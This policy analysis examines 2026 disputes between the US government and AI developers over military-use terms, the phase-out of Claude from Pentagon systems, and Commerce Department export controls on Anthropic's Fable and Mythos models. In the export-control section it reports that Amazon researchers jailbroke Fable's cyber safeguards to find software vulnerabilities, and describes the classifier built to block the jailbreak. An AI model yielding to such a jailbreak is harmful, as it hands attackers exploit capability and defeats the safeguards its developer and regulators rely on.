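OpenAI's control over its safeguards may protect its limits on military use better than the wording of its contract does. OpenAI says it runs the model in the cloud, where it can update its filters and check for breaches, and does not install copies on devices such as drones. Anthropic's contract had firmer wording, but the company could not see or change what the Pentagon did with an installed model. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it could block a military use more easily than Anthropic could, even though the Pentagon had complained about a supplier having a veto.

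Outsiders cannot check much of this. In March The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets, and Bullock warned that other parts of the contract might undermine the published ones. The contract papers that The Intercept later obtained include an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February, but the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may provide for oversight.

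The same papers led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had promised a model that refused fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a version of the contract that asked for "minimal refusal rates" and a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, that seemed to accept that version. OpenAI says the version was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI is right, this is a small example of a company refusing the Pentagon's request to change how a model behaved and still getting the deal.

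The Pentagon's concession on surveillance is harder to explain, because it came within three days of Anthropic's exclusion. One official told Axios that the concession proved the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Perhaps the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public defiance than to the restriction itself. The Pentagon's need for OpenAI is at least as good an explanation, because it had just decided to give up the only model on its classified networks and could not easily do without OpenAI as well.

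### Money, classified work and cloud sales

The money on offer in 2026 was too small to explain why the companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even at their ceilings, the 2025 awards were a tiny share of the companies' revenue, and the May announcement included no commitment to a specific amount.

The prospect of becoming the main supplier of classified AI gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Yet it went from "not close" to a signed deal in four days, and its safeguards can't have improved much in that time. The bigger change was that Anthropic was on its way out and the Pentagon urgently wanted a replacement, which gave OpenAI a better opportunity and probably better terms.

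The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* suggests that OpenAI had been happy to leave the burden of classified work to Anthropic. If so, OpenAI also had a less commercial reason to step in, because somebody had to supply the armed forces once Anthropic was gone. OpenAI gives a similar reason, saying that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models".

The choice was simpler for the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. They can earn money from classified computing whichever model the Pentagon prefers, and they had not publicly staked their reputations on limits like Anthropic's. Google sells both models and cloud services, so refusing the term for Gemini could have disadvantaged it against cloud rivals that had accepted. How much this influenced Google is unknown.

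None of the companies has a secure position, because the Pentagon chose eight of them. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". A company that signed in the hope of becoming as hard to replace as Claude had been was unlikely to succeed.

### Fear, goodwill and conviction

Before the break, an official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other three negotiations. But given the dates, fear explains some of the agreements better than others.

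xAI needed little pressure. Its founder, Elon Musk, had attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" for their approach to safety, and xAI was the only frontier developer to bid fully in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's bid was limited to translating voice commands into digital instructions. SpaceX also gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, so Musk had a commercial reason to keep officials happy. But since xAI seems to have had no objection to the term, its agreement is poor evidence that the Pentagon had any leverage over it.

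Fear better explains OpenAI's decision, since it signed on the same day that the government showed what it would do to a company that refused. OpenAI says it wanted to "de-escalate" matters between the Pentagon and AI developers, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. That objection is consistent with OpenAI wanting to avoid the same threat.

Google had more time to consider its decision, which it made in late April. By then a judge had blocked Hegseth's wider boycott of Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit had left the narrower designation in force. Nolan observes that Google could argue refusing would bring serious legal and business risks. It could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the term.

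Google was still willing to turn down some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that the company left a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme at about the time it signed the classified deal. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Quietly declining one project was presumably much safer than publicly refusing a term that Hegseth wanted in every contract.

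Companies might also have hoped for goodwill on other matters, such as export rules, data centres or competition cases. This is plausible for all of them but almost impossible to test, because a company can benefit from goodwill that it never asked for and officials never offered.

Some executives may have believed that elected governments should decide how to use military technology. OpenAI wrote that it believed "strongly in democracy", and Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces, but companies would say such things whatever their reasons. OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence, though it is mixed. The company accepted the Pentagon's general principle but also claimed three "red lines" of its own, which it would not have needed if it wanted to leave every lawful use to the government. Anthropic had two red lines, and OpenAI's third covered high-stakes automated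 decisions such as social credit scores.

### Why refusing together was difficult

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions, and Google says it opposes the same uses. If all the developers had refused the any-lawful-use term, the Pentagon might have dropped it. But each company had a reason to accept the term even if it would have preferred that the Pentagon drop it.

Suppose two developers are competing for classified work that will earn a total profit of 10. Accepting the Pentagon's terms reduces a developer's payoff by 3 because of resignations, lost customers and the risk of misuse. If both refuse, the Pentagon has no other supplier, so it drops the terms and they share the work. If only one accepts, it gets all the work, and the government imposes a penalty of 2 on the other.

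| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A loses 2, B gets 7 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 7, B loses 2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B would both rather refuse together and make 5 each than accept together and make 2 each. But if A expects B to refuse, A can raise its profit from 5 to 7 by accepting. If A expects B to accept, A makes 2 by accepting and loses 2 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting, regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

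With these numbers, the punishment makes no difference, because a developer that refused alone would get nothing even without it, which is worse than the 2 it would get by accepting. The punishment matters when accepting does a developer more harm. If that harm is 6, a developer that expects its rival to refuse will refuse too, because winning all the work would leave it with 4 instead of 5. If it expects its rival to accept, it will also accept, to lose 1 instead of 2. Without the punishment, it would refuse in both cases. The government's threats could therefore have led a company with strong objections to accept, but only if it thought its rivals would accept too.

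xAI had already accepted by the time OpenAI and Google decided, so they could no longer count on a united refusal. Even if all the companies had refused, the Pentagon might not have backed down, because Hegseth had publicly committed himself to the term and had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model. If a joint refusal had led to a long court fight and no sales, the companies might not have preferred it to accepting.

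The example also gives a company only two choices, to accept the term or refuse it. OpenAI accepted it and then negotiated limits that reduced the drawbacks of accepting. This was probably a better option than either choice in the table, though the Pentagon might not have offered it to a company it needed less.

There is no public evidence that the companies agreed to act together, and antitrust law may have discouraged them from doing so. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle with Anthropic, and Altman kept pressing for this after the deal. That might have helped Anthropic return, but by accepting the deal OpenAI had already given up its strongest way to help, which was to refuse the Pentagon's terms too.

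The Pentagon seems to have understood the advantage of dealing with the companies separately. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. She asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had made any of them an offer it had not made to Anthropic.

### Protests by employees

Employees at the rival companies found it easier to act together than their employers did. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signatories. They were individual engineers, researchers and other staff, not the companies named in the headline. In March, more than 900 Google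 employees and over 100 from OpenAI also signed a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate*.

Protests like these could in principle end the dilemma by making it harder for every company to accept. Axios reported that Pentagon officials were furious about Amodei's public refusal, partly because they thought he was appealing to engineers at rival companies and could "poison the well" for later deals.

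An employee protest at Google failed to stop its classified deal with the Pentagon. About 600 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to reject it. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the agreement came hours after they published their letter. The letter eventually collected around 1,000 signatures, compared with more than 3,000 for the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "shameful".

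Google also kept the deal quiet. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about it, because the company had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed. An internal memo discussed military partnerships without mentioning the agreement. Employees who didn't know about the contract couldn't easily organise against it, and by April those who did know could see that two competitors had already signed similar contracts.

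OpenAI's employees were more successful, or at least had luckier timing. The deal caused dissent inside the company and at least one senior resignation, and Altman obtained the new surveillance wording within three days. But customers were also protesting then, so it is hard to say which group persuaded him.

### What accepting cost OpenAI

The market research firm Sensor Tower tracked the public's reaction day by day. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

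These percentages make the damage look larger than it was. Few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a small share of its users. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday, but Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2%. Its US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

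It is much less clear whether the reaction lasted. Lee's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, and from Saturday to that day they averaged three times their level over the previous month. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Anthropic's later growth does not settle the question, because most of it could have come from better models and business customers who cared little about the Pentagon.

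At OpenAI's rumoured run rate in early 2026, losing 1% of its revenue would have cost it $250 million a year, more than the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 award. Altman, who admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", therefore had a good commercial reason to improve the contract quickly.

Google faced a milder reaction than OpenAI when it signed in April, even though its published terms were weaker. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that, after the anger at OpenAI, Google seemed to hope people had moved on and would treat such deals as "the new normal".

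## How hard it was for the Pentagon to replace Claude

The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI gave the Pentagon other models, but it still had to remove Claude from systems that relied on it, which took about seven months. The phase-out is the closest thing to a real measurement of how easily a buyer can replace one frontier AI model with another, because a large buyer with an urgent reason to leave had to move its work to other suppliers by a fixed date.

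Senior Pentagon officials seem to have realized how much they depended on Claude only in January 2026. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that the model might refuse a request or stop working in the next such operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael took this worry to Hegseth and that it shocked the department's leaders. The Pentagon had told Anthropic months earlier to drop its restrictions, so the discovery made an existing dispute more urgent.

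### Where Claude sat

The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir (Mathews 2026). The most important product was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. In such a system, Palantir's software collects the relevant data, sends it to the model and displays the answer, so an officer may never deal with the model directly.

Claude ran on approved cloud platforms. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon cleared it for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Its position was even stronger on classified networks, where no other model was in use.

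Contractors also used Claude, either as a component of their products or to help engineers write ordinary software. The ordinary software is easy to deal with because finished code keeps working after the company stops using Claude, but products that contain the model need a new one. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that hundreds of companies were in limbo and that Microsoft had asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to avoid the extra work.

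Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" partly because its sales approach included placing its own engineers with customers to get the model working. Its competitors had done this less aggressively.

### What makes a military model costly to replace

A model needs security accreditation before anyone may put it on a secret network. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. At that pace, if every replacement had started from nothing in March 2026, none would have been ready before September 2027. The Pentagon avoided that wait because its other suppliers had a head start. For example, the government had already approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models for the highest classification level, though the armed forces were not yet using it in place of Claude.

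Integration with other software also made Claude hard to replace. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said on 12 March that the company's products were "integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Software built around a model depends on details such as the format of each request, the tools the model can call and the layout of its answers. If a new model puts a map reference in a different place, the next program may misread it or fail to read it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

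Staff then have to retest each workflow with the new model. A prompt that analysts have refined for Claude may do worse with another model, and they can't tell without trying it. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 2% of the reports it summarises, and the Pentagon wants to know whether the replacement makes mistakes in 4%. By the usual statistical standards, testers need about 1,100 reports per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If an analyst takes ten minutes to check each summary, testing the new model on this one workflow takes more than 180 hours.

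The Pentagon would have had to do some of this work anyway, because it tests each new version of a model before installing it, and developers release new versions every few months. A customer that stays with Anthropic also has to retest its prompts when the next Claude comes out. Only the work beyond an ordinary upgrade is due to switching, so a buyer is less locked in to a language model than to an aircraft that stays in service for 40 years.

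Habit probably mattered less for Maven's users than for civilian officials using chatbots, because Maven's users see Palantir's screens whichever model is behind them. A gap in ability between Claude and its replacements could have mattered more. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the break with Anthropic and was unlikely to say that the replacements were worse. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of it while removing the old ones.

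### The phase-out from March to October

The president's six-month limit would have expired on 27 August. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That moved the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense later obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

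The two memos were nearly identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week before. The Pentagon's lawyers most likely wanted an order that relied on its ordinary freedom to choose suppliers, which Lin had not restricted.

Davies also allowed for exemptions from the start. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that they were for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", in which a mission-critical activity had "no viable alternative", and that a unit seeking one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The exemptions made sense for a buyer that could not be sure of finding a substitute, but they fitted badly with the claim that Claude was dangerous, because they would have left it in the most critical work.

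The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping them identify potential targets quickly. The government had therefore announced its punishment of Anthropic before it could do without Claude.

Officials and Palantir later gave several figures for how much work had moved.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | What it covers | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | The Pentagon | Its AI workflows | At least two-thirds |
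| 10 September | Emil Michael | Classified systems | About 90% |
| 10 September | Emil Michael | Maven and other Palantir work | All, "months ago" |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar of Palantir | The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models | All |

The June figure comes from a post on X described in Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). It counts workflows, which are repeated jobs in which the model does some of the steps, and gives each one equal weight. A command with 300 workflows could truthfully report that two-thirds had moved if it had moved the 200 that draft emails and slides but not the 100 that support intelligence and planning. A week earlier, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems, so some of the hardest work may not have moved yet.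 However, Michael's "months ago" suggests that Maven had moved by early summer, and Maven was not an easy case. The figure also doesn't show whether the new models did the work as well as Claude had.

If the June and September figures measured the same thing, the pace slowed by more than half. The first two-thirds took 108 days from the president's order, and the next 23 percentage points took 87. That would be expected if units moved their easiest work first. But the June figure covers all AI workflows and the September figure covers only classified systems, so the comparison is loose.

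Michael expected to finish replacing Claude by the end of September. On 25 September, four days before the Pentagon's deadline, the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion of Anthropic, so the Pentagon had no legal reason to stop (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 11 October Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that Anthropic's models had already been replaced with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

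The Pentagon therefore seems to have finished on time or close to it. The claim of "no operational impact" deserves more caution, because Sankar's company sells the system and did much of the switching. Comparing error rates, or the time analysts took on the same task, before and after the change would provide much better evidence. It is also unclear how many exemptions the Pentagon granted and whether any are still in force.

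The phase-out was an easier test than the sudden failure Michael had feared, because Anthropic could not switch off an installed model and had offered to help with the move. The Pentagon also had seven months to replace Claude, only two fewer than the nine Google gave it in 2018. A future break with OpenAI, which says it runs its model in the cloud, could be more abrupt unless the contract requires the company to keep providing the model.

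By October the Pentagon could have dropped any one developer more easily than it could have dropped Anthropic in February. That made a Pentagon threat to leave more believable, but the developer would still have lost the same small sum.

### Why agencies still wanted Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, parts of the government were trying to get Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and was one of the model's early users, was reportedly adopting it within days of Davies's second order to remove all Anthropic software. In late August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government was still discussing work on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

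This demand got Anthropic back into talks with the White House in April. It also damaged the government's legal case, because Judge Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not seek the company's help with sensitive systems.

There is no sign that Anthropic got better terms from the Pentagon itself because of Mythos. On 14 June Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown the company out "forever", and Michael continued the removal all summer. The officials who wanted Mythos were often not the ones who wanted to punish Anthropic. A supplier in this position can bargain with the agency that needs it and ignore the one that doesn't, unless a senior official forces the agencies to act together.

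How easily an agency can replace a model depends on the task as much as on the supplier. For office work, a model only has to be good enough, and several companies can supply one that is. If Claude writes an acceptable summary 97% of the time and a competitor does so 96% of the time, the agency loses very little by switching.

Finding software flaws is different because defenders are racing attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 serious flaws, of which the best model finds 90 and the next-best finds 60. An agency that uses the weaker model leaves 40 flaws open instead of 10, and an attacker may need only one. Buying more copies of the weaker model doesn't help much if they all miss the same flaws. An agency could therefore replace Claude for drafting memos and still badly want Mythos for finding flaws.

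Such an advantage may not last long. In June officials were alarmed that a user could get Fable 5, another new Anthropic model, to reveal software vulnerabilities. According to Roytburg, Anthropic replied that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Anthropic was trying to get an export restriction lifted, so it had an incentive to play down how unusual its model was. But if that claim was even partly right, an agency could do without its best model by waiting a few months for a competitor to catch up, though some flaws would go undiscovered in the meantime.

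### What it costs to avoid depending on one supplier

The Pentagon's main remedy is to use several suppliers, which Michael said would also protect it if one developer's model fell behind the others.

A second supplier reduces the risk less if one event could make both unavailable. Both developers might object to the same demand, for example, or depend on the same cloud company. If each has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if there is a 3% chance that one event makes both unavailable, the chance of losing both is at least 3%, however reliable each supplier is otherwise.

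The Pentagon also has to accredit, integrate and test every extra model. Language models behave differently from one another, so a backup has to be in regular use to be ready, unlike a second source for microchips, which made the same chip and could be kept in reserve. Splitting the work among eight companies protects the Pentagon against losing a supplier, but it also makes the Pentagon a smaller customer for each company, which reduces its influence over them.

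Portable interfaces, software layers that let an application send the same request to different models, make switching easier. Since the dispute, Palantir has put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely, Sankar said in an interview reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). He had already told CBS that people who build applications on Palantir's software can choose their model, and that this choice was driving the company's commercial growth.

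A common interface for several models either leaves out features that only one model has or needs special code for each model, which brings back some of the integration work. The bigger drawback is dependence on whoever owns the interface. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven fairly easily, but changing Maven itself would mean replacing the data connections and displays and retraining everyone who uses it. Palantir, which makes Maven, has come out of the dispute in a stronger position than any of the developers, and it still works with Anthropic for other customers.

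Open-weight models offer more independence. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a customer can run its own copy. The Pentagon now uses some, including Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Sankar. Nvidia could not take back a copy the Pentagon already holds, and it has no filters between the user and the model that it could tighten later.

The Pentagon has to pay for the computers whether or not anyone uses them. If a secure cluster costs $3 million a year to run and a commercial developer charges $5 per million tokens, the cluster is cheaper only if it processes more than 600 billion tokens a year. A busy headquarters might process that many, but a small unit would not. The Pentagon must also find its own staff to secure and maintain the system.

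An open-weight model can also be less capable, and its developer may stop publishing new versions. Sankar says Chinese developers are behind the frontier for now, and he expects them to stop publishing new versions once they catch up. An old copy would keep working but fall further behind each year, which would matter little for sorting documents but a great deal for finding software flaws before an enemy does.

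The government can also run the system through which its staff use AI, as the Pentagon does with GenAI.mil. This lets it control access, records and security, and add or remove a model for everyone at once. Around the end of August, the Pentagon added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the platform.

That control may slow staff down. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features more than the models, and complained of being unable to build agents or connect GenAI.mil to email. Access evidently varied, because the Pentagon had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Still, if such complaints are common, the Pentagon is losing some of the productivity it expected from AI because of its own platform, whichever company's model it buys.

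If the Pentagon trained its own frontier model, it would no longer depend on commercial developers, but the computing would cost far more than its AI budget allows. A government laboratory could affordably build a small model for a narrow job, such as sorting satellite images, but that model would not have replaced Claude in Maven.

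## Export restrictions and other pressure that does not come from buying

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which regulates exports, got Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide in one evening. The department did this without cancelling any purchases. By comparison, the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude from its own systems.

### The order of 12 June

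Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who used it to find and fix security flaws.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

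Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own employees and people living in the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept serving American companies that could vouch for their staff, so the short deadline made the order reach much further than its wording.

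Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

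Commerce stretched both of them. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Commerce also used a rule about particular countries to justify a worldwide restriction.

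In a letter, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and judges rarely rule on a case like this that quickly.

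### Why Commerce acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited as his reason the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the findings, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

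Other explanations soon appeared. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. That suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos, whose users gain little from a way around Fable's safeguards because they already have a version with fewer of them.

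The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also thought the danger was exaggerated. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

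Some people suspected that the government was again punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but fear of cyberattacks explains more of what officials did. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, saw a pattern in which the administration increased the pressure each time the company declined a request. Sacks denied any connection. Singling out one company for something its competitors' models could also do does look odd. But officials were not worried about Anthropic alone, since on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners after a government request. Officials also lifted the order without any announced change to Anthropic's two military restrictions. Bad relations may well have made them quicker to act and less willing to listen.

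### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic had already yielded to government pressure once that spring. Officials had considered export controls weeks earlier because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They held off after Anthropic revoked the access.

In June, Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington for talks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, starting with organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report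 malicious activity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier the company trained, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

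Some of these concessions were probably minor for Anthropic. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and it says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is fair and open. According to Anthropic, government testers also thought its old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, so the new classifier may have been only a small improvement.

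The classifier is still good evidence of leverage because it changed the product Anthropic sold to everyone, but the government got that change as a regulator, not a customer. The withdrawal is stronger evidence because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite openly disagreeing with it.

Lutnick attributed the end of the controls to these commitments. By then he also faced questions from Congress, a lawsuit and complaints from the security industry. Officials had wanted a few weeks to strengthen their own systems, and that time had nearly passed. Any of these could have shortened the dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane notes that it set no criteria for doing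 so and offered no right of appeal.

### Export controls beside a cancelled contract

The export order took effect in under five hours, while the Pentagon needed months because it depended on Claude. A regulator can act faster than a customer partly because other people bear most of the disruption.

The order also put more money at risk than the loss of Pentagon sales would have. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion in May, or $129 million a day, so the $150 million a year it expected from the Pentagon was little more than one day's revenue. At that rate it would have earned about $2.3 billion over the 18 days, and losing 6.5% of that would have matched a full year of Pentagon sales. The actual loss could have been smaller, because both models were only three days old and customers could still use the older ones. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have threatened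 the whole company.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Roytburg put its valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June, so a fall of 1% would have cost its owners almost $10 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimated chance of Anthropic going public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected the delay to come mainly from regulators' questions about how Anthropic described the new risk, not from investors losing interest. Business Standard reported that Anthropic published its prospectus in October anyway, with a warning that the government could take similar action again.

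### The Defense Production Act and other powers

In February, the government threatened to use a different power, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Pete Hegseth was referring to this law when he spoke of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

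The law might not have worked. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less was a product it did not make. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that it only wanted the model it already had. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the plan to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because the government would have been forcing the company to supply a product that the government itself called dangerous.

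Hegseth chose the designation and never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. President Biden had used the act in 2023 to require AI developers to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. A reporting requirement is much easier to defend in court than a demand for a product on the government's terms.

Merger and competition review could also hurt developers, which rely on large investments from cloud companies. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships. The Justice Department later asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025. Both actions began before the Pentagon demanded the any-lawful-use term, so neither was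 an attempt to enforce it. Officials could use the same powers to enforce it in future, and a developer might accept the term even if no one mentioned those powers.

An investigation can do damage even if it finds nothing, because it costs money and worries customers and investors. Lutnick's June threat of charges against Anthropic was more specific than the president's in February, because it applied to breaking a particular order.

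| Power | What the government can do | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept and prioritise defence orders | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Merger and competition review | Block or change takeovers and partnerships | Used to examine AI partnerships; available as pressure over government sales |
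| Investigation and prosecution | Demand documents and bring charges | Threatened against Anthropic in February and June 2026 |

### Goodwill as a motive for cheap sales

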